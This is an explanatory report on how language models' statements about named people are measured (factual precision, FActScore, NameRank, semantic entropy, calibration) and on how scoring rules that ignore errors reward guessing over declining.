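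A recipe suggestion is easy to correct, so a guess there does little harm, especially if the model offers dishes from several cuisines. But readers of a real person's biography take "she" or "a Muslim" as a fact about that person, and a false criminal record based on an association can do serious damage. If the person is the user, the model can ask about the attribute. Otherwise, it can leave the attribute out or describe the group, since "about 90% of people in this occupation are women" remains true whoever the person is.

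Leaving people's attributes unlabelled can cause problems in research on whole populations. Pipal and colleagues had models label the race of 17,998 North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters, and 89.3% of those labels were right. A conventional classifier was right about 94.1% of the half it was most confident about. Haiku was especially likely to leave older Black voters unlabelled, which helped make the age gap between White and Black voters look 6 years larger than the true 4.3 years.

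Labelling everyone doesn't solve this, because wrong labels can make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose 70% of group A and 20% of group B support a party, and a fifth of the people under each label belong to the other group. Measured support is then 60% for A and 30% for B, so the 50-point gap looks like 30 points. In the North Carolina data, every tool that gave each voter a single label understated the gap in Democratic registration between White and Black voters by 36% to 65%.

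A method called BIRDiE came within about 1 percentage point of the true gap of 53 points. It keeps a probability for each race a voter might belong to and estimates these probabilities together with party registration, without assigning any voter a single race.

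## Measurements of accuracy about named people

The test on nineteenth-century philosophers scored each database field separately. Biographies are harder to score because one sentence can state several facts, some true and some false. Researchers split the text into *atomic claims*, each with one piece of information, and check every claim against a chosen source. The text's *factual precision* is the share of its claims that the source supports.

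### Scoring an invented biography

Suppose a model writes this about an invented person: "Tilde Varnbeck, born on 12 May 1961, is a Swedish chemist. She taught at Uppsala University, won the Halden Medal in 1998 and was convicted of fraud in 2004." A grader splits the text into six claims and compares them with a reference page, which is also invented.

| Atomic claim | Reference page | Label |
|---|---|---|
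| Varnbeck was born on 12 May 1961 | Gives 21 May 1961 | Contradicted |
| She is Swedish | Agrees | Supported |
| She is a chemist | Agrees | Supported |
| She taught at Uppsala University | Agrees | Supported |
| She won the Halden Medal in 1998 | No mention | Not supported |
| She was convicted of fraud in 2004 | No mention | Not supported |

The page supports three of the six claims, so factual precision is 50%. The result depends on how finely the grader splits the text. If the grader counts the year and day of birth as separate claims, the page supports four of the seven, and precision rises to 57%.

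Precision does not account for facts that the biography leaves out. To measure these omissions, the grader lists the facts on the reference page and calculates *factual recall*, the share of them that the biography covers. Suppose the page has eight facts: Varnbeck's birth date, nationality, profession, university post, a catalyst she discovered, a textbook, an academy membership and her retirement. The biography gets three of them right, so recall is 37.5%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.43.

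Weighted recall gives more credit for covering important facts. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question, and again for how central it is to the subject. They convert each rating r to a number from 0 to 1 using (r − 1)/4, then add the two numbers with chosen weights to get the fact's importance. Weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the facts. If Varnbeck's three covered facts add up to 2.5 and all eight add up to 5, weighted recall is 50%. This is higher than plain recall because the biography covers her profession but omits minor facts such as her retirement.

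### FActScore and the chatbots of 2023

Many later tests build on the method in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which splits a text into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and checks them separately. The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each biography, and a separate group labelled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. A system's FActScore is its average factual precision over the people it wrote about, so declining to answer does not lower it.

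The last two columns are calculated from the published label counts.

| System | Answered | Claims per answer | Supported (FActScore) | Not supported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 43.4% | 14.1% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 12.2% | 16.3% |

PerplexityAI could have scored close to 100% by copying each person's Wikipedia page. It lost more points for irrelevant claims than for unsupported ones, because it often copied search results that were barely related to the request. Wikipedia supported about 85% of its relevant claims. Having a citation did not indicate that a sentence was supported, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had one.

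Accuracy depended heavily on how often a person appeared in large collections of training text. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. PerplexityAI's precision also fell by half, even though it searches the web.

All three systems were less accurate towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies open with widely documented facts, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. A reader who checks only the first sentence will therefore tend to overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

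Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automated version. They used it to find that GPT-4 had about the same precision as ChatGPT but made 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37. If both had a precision of 60%, a GPT-4 biography would contain 37 supported claims and 24 unsupported ones, compared with 22 and 15 in a ChatGPT biography.

### Biographies by newer models

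Newer scores are hard to compare, even when they have the same name. LLM Stats' *FActScore* leaderboard lists 97.0% for xAI's Grok 4.1 and 1.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5's figure is apparently an error rate. If so, the model's precision is about 99%, and it should rank above Grok 4.1.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on the same 183 people and found factual precision of 6–14% and recall of 3–11%. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a precision of 13.3%, less than a quarter of ChatGPT's score in 2023, but it is unlikely to be that much worse. Min and colleagues' annotators could consult all of English Wikipedia, while the newer test used automatically retrieved passages, which yielded an average of only 11.4 facts per person. GPT-4o mini made about 2.5 claims for each of those facts, so if every claim needed its own supporting fact, even a flawless biography of that length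 would score only about 40%. Consistent with this explanation, most of the models' claims were unsupported rather than contradicted.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) avoided the problem of incomplete sources by checking biographies of himself. He is a software researcher at KTH in Sweden, and he asked each model once for a "biography of Martin Monperrus". Of the 33 models in his results, 13, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no false statements. Gemini 3 Pro made four, Grok 4 made nine, and gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with freely available weights, made at least ten.

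Many of the errors were close to the truth. Several models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, or placed it in Lille or Bordeaux instead of Rennes. Three credited him with a prestigious European research grant that he never received.

Monperrus's method counts errors without adjusting for length, which favours short answers. The shortest biography, by GPT-5 nano, had no errors, and the longest, by gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long and had the most. One answer per model about one person is also too little to rank the models reliably. As a published academic, Monperrus leaves far more public text than most people do, although he considers himself representative of ordinary people because he is not famous.

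### Short questions and the meaning of a hallucination rate

PersonQA is OpenAI's set of factual questions about people. According to Puneet Anand's compilation of figures from OpenAI's model cards, the documents the company publishes about new models, GPT-4.5 answered 78% of the questions correctly in February 2025 and had a hallucination rate of 19%. In April 2025, the smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 48%.

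More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Some questions are about people, such as an example in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) that asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The models have no web access and are told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

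The score rewards that choice. If c is the number of correct answers, i incorrect, p partly correct and a declined, then:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + p + a)

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. Some figures in the table are derived from the published ones. The first four models took the original test in 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 took version 1.1, whose results are on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

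| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but had a better net score because it declined to answer more often. The best score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 67 a year later, although version 1.1 of the test had dropped questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2's overall error rate is low mainly because it answers so many questions correctly. When it does not give the correct answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

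Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is third at 8%. A low rate is therefore not evidence of broad knowledge, and a model that always declined to answer would have a rate of 0%.

The definition of a hallucination rate also matters when comparing tests. If OpenAI's PersonQA rates are shares of all questions, the AA-Omniscience formula would change GPT-4.5's rate from 19% to 86% and o4-mini's from 48% to 75%. GPT-4.5 would then appear to hallucinate more than o4-mini, even though it made fewer errors overall.

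### NameRank and who the models recognise

A more basic measure, NameRank, tests whether a model can supply any information about a person beyond what the user has given it. Bojie Li and Noah Shi introduced it in July 2026 in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked 36 models one open question about each of 4,685 people, works, organisations and other subjects. The question gave the name and a short description, such as a person's job, employer and field. It asked what the model knew and told it to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the name. The models could not search the web.

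Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded each answer using a reference text. An answer earned credit only if it contained at least one specific fact that was true of that person, could not be guessed and did not follow from the description. If the question describes someone as a Fields Medal winner, the reply that they made major contributions to mathematics earns no credit, and neither does an accurate biography of a namesake. NameRank is the share of the 36 models that earned credit, so a score of 0.12 means that about four of them did.

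| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
| Researchers who introduced a named method | 0.65 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Authors of papers that won best-paper awards | 0.53 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Putnam Fellows, top scorers in a US university mathematics contest | 0.34 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 |
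| People listed as authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Invented people | at most 0.02 |

The near-zero scores for invented people suggest that guesses rarely earned credit. Asking in Chinese or rewording the question made little difference to the groups' scores.

The order of the groups is more reliable than the scores. When Li and Shi had three models judge the same sample of answers, all three ranked the groups in the same order, but their scores differed. Working researchers scored 0.42 with Gemini as the judge, 0.40 with Claude and 0.18 with GPT-5.1. Olympiad medallists scored 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03 with the same judges.

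### Why named works count for more than medals

Li and Shi argue that named works bring their creators more recognition than credentials do because the works are mentioned in more places. A software tool or scientific method with a distinctive name can appear in manuals, tutorials, news articles and other people's papers, often near its creator's name, while a medal may add only one line to a list of winners.

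They compared ten creators with their creations, and the creation scored higher in seven of the pairs, which supports the argument. Jiayi Weng, an OpenAI engineer, scored 0.22, while Tianshou, a software library he created, scored 0.78. Answers about Aman Sanger, a founder of the company that makes the code editor Cursor, always mentioned Cursor, but answers about Cursor never mentioned Sanger. The exceptions included Mira Murati, who was well known before founding Thinking Machines Lab. She scored 0.78, and the company scored 0.17.

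Adding the work's name to the question did not improve recognition of its creator. Across 11 creators, the average change was −0.01, because answers receive no credit for repeating a fact from the question. Reminding a model what someone made does not seem to give it access to other facts about them.

Being one of many contributors to a famous work also does little to raise a person's score, as the result for the GPT-5 authors shows. A work helps most when other texts connect it to one person. Even researchers who wrote foundational papers scored 0.45, about the same as the 0.46 for the ordinary researchers tested alongside them.

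Medals themselves seem to make little difference. The researchers tested all 103 medallists from China's 2009 national informatics olympiad. Gold medallists scored 0.10 on average, silver medallists 0.03 and bronze medallists 0.02. But the ten lowest-ranked gold medallists did not differ significantly from the ten highest-ranked silver medallists, although a modest effect could go undetected in groups this small. The highest score, 0.39, went to a gold medallist who became a professor at Stanford.

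The gap between medallists and working researchers comes partly from how the groups were chosen. The researchers all had between 500 and 30,000 citations, so all of them had published, while the olympiad groups included medallists who went into careers that leave few public traces. The gap is good evidence that documentation matters, but it does not show that winning a medal reduces anyone's chance of recognition.

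How famous someone is can differ from how much is written about them. NameRank correlated strongly with Wikipedia page views among actors (0.83) and athletes (0.86), but only weakly among computer science faculty (0.11) and little-known researchers (0.05). Many people can also use something without writing its name. For example, a website that tracked US visa appointments had a peak audience of nearly a million but a NameRank score of only 0.39.

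Academic standing also only partly predicts which researchers the models recognise. The h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each, explained about 22% of the differences between researchers. At similar citation counts, the models recognised researchers at MIT and Berkeley more often than those at two other Californian universities. Computer scientists at US institutions averaged 0.64 and those at Chinese ones 0.33, though the Chinese sample had only eight people. Li and Shi attribute such gaps to the amount of English text about each place's researchers. They could not count that text in the models' training data, so their explanation is an inference.

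### Models that never refuse

When models in the NameRank test did not recognise a name, some usually answered "unknown", while others always wrote a confident biography. Across the whole test, about a third of the roughly 128,000 answers that were not refusals contained no fact that earned credit. Some of these answers were only vague, and others were entirely invented. The most extreme inventions were about little-known researchers with common names.

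A model's refusals affect what a reader can infer from the biographies it writes. Suppose a model has learned specific facts about only 40 of 100 researchers. If it refuses to describe the other 60, the existence of a biography is good evidence that the model has learned something about that person. If it writes biographies of all 100, a reader can't use the existence of a biography to identify the 40 it has learned about.

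Fluency and relevance don't distinguish answers that earned credit from those that didn't. The researchers measured how similar each answer was in meaning to the reference text, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Answers that earned credit averaged 0.88 and the rest 0.80, but the scores overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate the two groups. An invented biography of a computer scientist resembles a real one because it covers the same field and the same kinds of achievement.

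NameRank requires only one correct fact, so it can't show whether the rest of a biography is true. Measuring factual precision would reveal errors that measuring recognition would not, such as the false titles that the small Bielik models gave Polish athletes.

### Asking models whom they know

A simpler method would be to ask a model how much it knows about someone. Li and Shi tried this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 400 real subjects and 30 invented ones. They showed each model 3,350 pairs of subjects and asked which one it knew more about. They then used each model's choices to rank the subjects, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games.

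The rankings mostly followed how widely known a subject was, with a correlation of 0.72–0.76 with the share of the 36 models that had information about the subject. But among the subjects a model had information about, its ranking had almost no correlation with its own scores (−0.09 to 0.04). The three models' rankings agreed closely with one another, at about 0.90. A model's stated familiarity with a person therefore seems to reflect how well known the person is, not how much the model can recall.

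The missing link with the models' own scores is weaker evidence than it appears, because each score came from a single answer and depended partly on how specific the reference text was. Both factors would hide some of any real relationship. The models also rarely chose by fame alone. When they had knowledge of only the less famous of two subjects, they picked the more famous one as the subject they knew more about at most 9% of the time. More often, they did not choose either one.

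The models preferred an invented subject to a familiar one in only one of 684 pairs. Choosing between two subjects is easier than judging an unfamiliar name alone, and in *When the Text Is Silent* newer models sometimes claimed to recognise invented names.

### People, sources and judges behind a score

All these tests need a record to check against, which excludes most people. Min and colleagues chose only people with Wikipedia pages, and NameRank needs enough public information to write a reference text. For someone with no public record, only that person or an acquaintance could identify the errors, as Monperrus did for himself. Testing models on invented names is a partial substitute, because every specific claim about an invented person is false. Such tests show how readily a model makes things up, but not how it handles the few scattered facts that may exist about a private person.

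The tests also make it easier to identify the right person. NameRank's questions include a description, and Monperrus has no known namesakes. But users often type just a name, and many names belong to thousands of people. Automated grading can miss the resulting errors, because a grading program that retrieves a namesake's page may mark the namesake's achievements as supported.

A biography can have high precision and still mislead by leaving something out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. An omission matters more when a biography says that someone was charged with fraud but leaves out the acquittal. Every claim in that biography may be true, so its precision can be 100%. Its recall would fall, but no more than for any other missing fact unless the grader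 gives the acquittal extra weight.

Using a different source can change the score even if the text stays the same. Suppose Varnbeck did win the Halden Medal and a local newspaper reported it. Adding the newspaper to the reference material would raise her biography's precision from 50% to 67%. When Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported, seven were absent from the relevant Wikipedia pages, three were annotators' mistakes, and one reflected an error in Wikipedia. Gaps in the philosophers test's database caused a similar problem.

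Automated judges add errors. When ChatGPT graded its own claims from memory, it estimated a precision of 90.1%, compared with 58.3% from human annotators. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, its estimate was 65.1%. The best automated method for ChatGPT's biographies came within half a percentage point of the human score, but a close average does not mean that the individual verdicts are right. Random labels would give 50%, only 8.3 points below the human score, because claims wrongly marked true offset claims wrongly marked false. A judge that checks only whether claims are true may also give credit for irrelevant claims.

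Monperrus tested judges on an easier task by giving them a list of false statements that he had already found. Gemini 3 Pro matched the statements to the biographies with an F1 score of 0.93, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.29. Even a perfect score on this task would not show that a judge could find a new error.

Finally, standard precision treats all errors as equally serious, so a text that falsely calls a person a criminal can score higher than one that gives a wrong birth date instead. Suppose the claim that Varnbeck was convicted of fraud is false. If an editor corrects her birth date but leaves the conviction in, the reference page supports four of six claims, a precision of 67%. If the editor removes the conviction but leaves the wrong date, the page supports three of five, or 60%.

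Separating contradicted claims from unsupported ones does not solve this. Reference pages list birth dates but not the crimes that people did not commit, so the wrong date counts as contradicted, while the false conviction counts only as unsupported, as does the real medal. The importance weights of Jafari and colleagues do not help either, because they apply only to facts in the source, which do not include the false crime. A score that reflected harm would need a separate penalty for each kind of false claim. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong date and 100 for a false conviction, the version without the conviction would score far better.

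## Whether models can detect their own guesses and decline to answer

Every score for a biography depends on a reference page, which someone reading a chatbot's answer usually doesn't have. Readers would benefit if the chatbot could identify which of its claims are guesses and leave them out. The familiarity signals inside some models help only partly. Other methods use a model's output, either the probability it gives to a claim or the agreement between its answers to a repeated question. The model must also withhold the guesses it detects, but most tests give it no credit for doing so.

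### Likelihood as a sign of truth

If likelihood were a good guide to truth, a model would give true statements a higher probability than false ones. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Truth in Contrast* with 48,680 statements in eight languages about animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts. They used 12 Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version.

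Their main measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, halfway between random guessing (0.5) and perfect (1).

The table compares four of the ten methods. The first two use only the statement's likelihood. The third is the researchers' own contrast score. The fourth asks the model whether the statement is true or false and compares the probabilities of the two replies.

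| Language | Maximum sequence probability | Negative log-likelihood | Contrast score | Asking "true or false?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| French | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| German | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Portuguese | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Thai | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
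| Hindi | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Maximum sequence probability did barely better than chance in every language. Negative log-likelihood did better, especially in English, so likelihood carries some information about truth, but it also depends on how common the words and phrasing are.

The contrast score is meant to remove such influences. It measures the likelihood of the same claim after two different introductions, such as "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:". For a claim y with n tokens:

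E(y) = [ln q(y | "true") − ln q(y | "false")] / n

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(E(y) + a))

Here q is the probability the model gives to the claim after each introduction, and a is the natural logarithm of the ratio of true to false statements in the test, so a is 0 if there are equally many of each. Srey and colleagues averaged E over five wordings of the introductions.

Suppose claim A uses common words and claim B rare ones, and both have ten tokens. Claim A has a log probability of −20 after the "true" introduction and −19 after the "false" one. Claim B has −45 and −48. A is far more likely than B after either introduction, but B has the higher E, which is the difference per token. E is −0.1 for A, which is slightly more likely after the "false" introduction, and +0.3 for B, which is more likely after the "true" one. The rarity of B's words lowers both of its log probabilities, so its effect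 cancels out in the subtraction.

The resulting confidences are 0.475 for A and 0.574 for B. Scores this close to one half can look well calibrated without being very useful. When half the statements are true, a method that always reported 50% would have no gap between its confidence and the share of true statements. The contrast score had the smallest average gap, 0.115, and its gap was only about 0.06 in Hindi and Thai, where it was worst at telling true from false. The gap grew to about 0.4 when the mix of true and false statements became very uneven and the researchers left *a* at 0. A chatbot's operator would face the same difficulty, since nobody knows in advance what share of its claims about little-known people are false.

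Post-training, which produces the versions people talk to, made the models' probabilities less informative about truth. The contrast score had an AUROC of 0.74 for base models given plain text and 0.65 for post-trained models in the chat format. For the true-or-false question, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55.

Srey and colleagues tested whether training on the score improves biographies, though they did not use it to find errors in them. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters so that Hindi statements received the same contrast scores as their English translations, then had it write biographies of 50 people from the FActScore set. The precision of its Hindi biographies rose from 27.5% to 32.9%, and the number of correct claims per person rose from 3.2 to 3.6. The English biographies gained only one percentage point in precision and contained slightly fewer correct claims.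 None of the training statements came from biographies, so some of the benefit seems to carry over to facts about people, though 50 people is a small sample.

### Asking again and comparing the meanings

Another approach is to ask the same question several times. A model that has learned someone's birthday should keep giving the same date, and one that is guessing should give different dates. The answers need to be grouped by meaning before they are compared, because "4 May", "May 4th" and "She was born on 4 May" are different strings that make the same claim.

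Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. They sampled ten answers to each question and had a second language model check whether each of two answers implied the other, given the question. If so, the two went into the same group. They then calculated the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

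P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If a model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in the group works about as well. Entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai form three groups of one answer each, so their entropy is 1.58 bits (using base-2 logarithms), the highest possible for three answers.

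Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, averaged 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the models' internal states.

Checking a biography for guesses takes an extra step, because two versions may differ only in which facts they mention. The researchers had GPT-4 write about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and split the texts into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims whose answers varied were more likely to be false, and the method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true.

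Sorting answers by meaning can fail with dates. When a model gave a launch date as "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others, the method put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although the answers were compatible. The same could happen with a birth date if some answers give only the year.

Comparing repeated answers to the same question can also reveal uncertainty that token probabilities don't show. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at almost 100% probability. The right answer was B. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C, with an entropy of 1.92 bits. A token with almost 100% probability should come up nearly every time, so these samples were presumably drawn with more randomness. The amount of uncertainty this check finds therefore depends partly on the sampling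 settings.

### A shifting birthday and a stable falsehood

Repeated questions reveal only errors that change. Suppose a model answers ten times when someone was born.

| The ten answers | Semantic entropy | What the check suggests | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different dates | 3.32 bits | A guess | At least nine are wrong |
| The right date every time | 0 bits | Reliable | All are right |
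| The same wrong date every time | 0 bits | Reliable | All are wrong |

The last case could arise if many web pages had copied the same wrong date, or if a model had become overconfident, as Zucchet and colleagues' small model did about people it had never seen. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed the method for *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

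In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats across samples. They classed an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's most probable answer. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent errors and 0.82–0.92 for other errors.

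This failure follows largely from the definition, since a method that looks for disagreement can't find it in answers selected for agreeing. Methods that don't rely on disagreement also did worse on stable errors, which is more informative. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.67–0.85 for shifting errors and 0.53–0.75 for stable ones. Larger models made far fewer shifting errors but about as many stable ones, so stable errors may make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger.

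A second model can help detect stable errors. A larger Llama model made the same stable error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model had made one. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal states of the model that gave the answer, then added a second classifier based on another model's reading of that answer. Adding the second classifier raised the AUROC for stable errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. But models can share errors about people, as the test on scientists showed.

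Smaller studies describe related problems with using entropy to detect guesses. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave confident wrong answers to short questions, and suggested combining entropy with a classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), the entropy signal reversed when questions asked for citations, so citations need checking against an outside source. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" does so with low entropy, just as it does when stating a well-known fact, so a program has to identify refusals before using the entropy score.

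### Calibration over meanings

How often a stable answer is wrong depends on the model's calibration, which can be measured over meanings instead of tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if the largest group is right on about 70% of the questions where it holds 70% of the answers.

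In more than 650 tests with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. This held even for the smallest models and on the hard factual questions of SimpleQA. If such a model had no information about a person's birthday and was asked for it 50 times, its answers would be scattered across the year, and a program could easily recognise them as guesses.

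Nakkiran and colleagues argue, much as Kalai and colleagues do for a small δ, that a model with a gap between confidence and accuracy could easily lower its training loss. This argument applies only if the model has learned by imitating text and can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed.

Neither condition is certain to hold in a deployed chatbot. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, fine-tuning on example answers harmed calibration only a little, but further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers harmed it a lot. Step-by-step reasoning also harmed calibration in mathematics, where a model can't predict its answer before working it out. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but often only modestly more common than the others.

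In a well-calibrated model, an answer that appears in all 50 samples should almost always be correct. False answers that stay the same across samples should be more common after post-training, and the models that Tan and colleagues tested were post-trained. Nobody has yet compared how many of these stable errors about people the same model makes before and after post-training.

Asking models how confident they are does not avoid the problem. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that when SimpleQA's creators did this, every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy.

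### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Even a model whose guesses are easy to detect may keep guessing if developers select and train models by accuracy. Under plain accuracy, a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A blind guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while declining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring, declining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is.

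If each error lowers the score by 1 point, the same guess scores 1/365 − 364/365 on average, or about −0.99. Declining still scores 0, so it is now a much better choice.

More generally, suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and an error costs L points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If t is the confidence a model should have before it answers, then t = L/(1 + L), and solving for L gives

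L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The table gives the average score for answering at four thresholds.

| Required confidence t | Penalty L | Blind guess at a birthday | Answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.003 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AA-Omniscience's net score corresponds to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

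Most tests do not penalize wrong guesses. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. Under its scoring instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A reply that invents part of someone's career could therefore score higher than "I don't know".

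Two smaller OpenAI models show the effect on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

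In the first comparison, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score −0.05 and o4-mini −0.56. When both models were told that declining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. It had evidently declined a few questions before that it could have answered correctly. Answering nearly every question gave it about 6 more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

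### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose giving models *open rubrics*, which state how a test scores errors and abstentions. They tried the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. To reduce hallucinations, they had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined.

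The researchers first ran the test without stating any scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and may contain rounding errors.

| Model | Correct, single answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
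| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it removed some correct answers too, so every model's accuracy fell. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. If each error were penalized by even 0.6 points, all four models would score higher with the check.

Some errors remained because both answers were wrong in the same way or because the model misjudged whether they were consistent. As a result, Claude Opus 4.5 still answered one question in five incorrectly.

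The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. The next table shows average scores without and with the check.

| Model | No penalty: single answer | No penalty: with check | Penalty of 1: single answer | Penalty of 1: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

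The check now improved every score. But in the comparison without a penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. Those two columns show that a second attempt helps a little, but they don't measure the value of abstaining.

Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the consistency check. With a 1-point penalty for each error, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was not stated and 0.18 when it was, because it declined more often. The check alone raised the score to 0.28, and the two together raised it to 0.30, so most of the improvement for GPT-5 came from the check.

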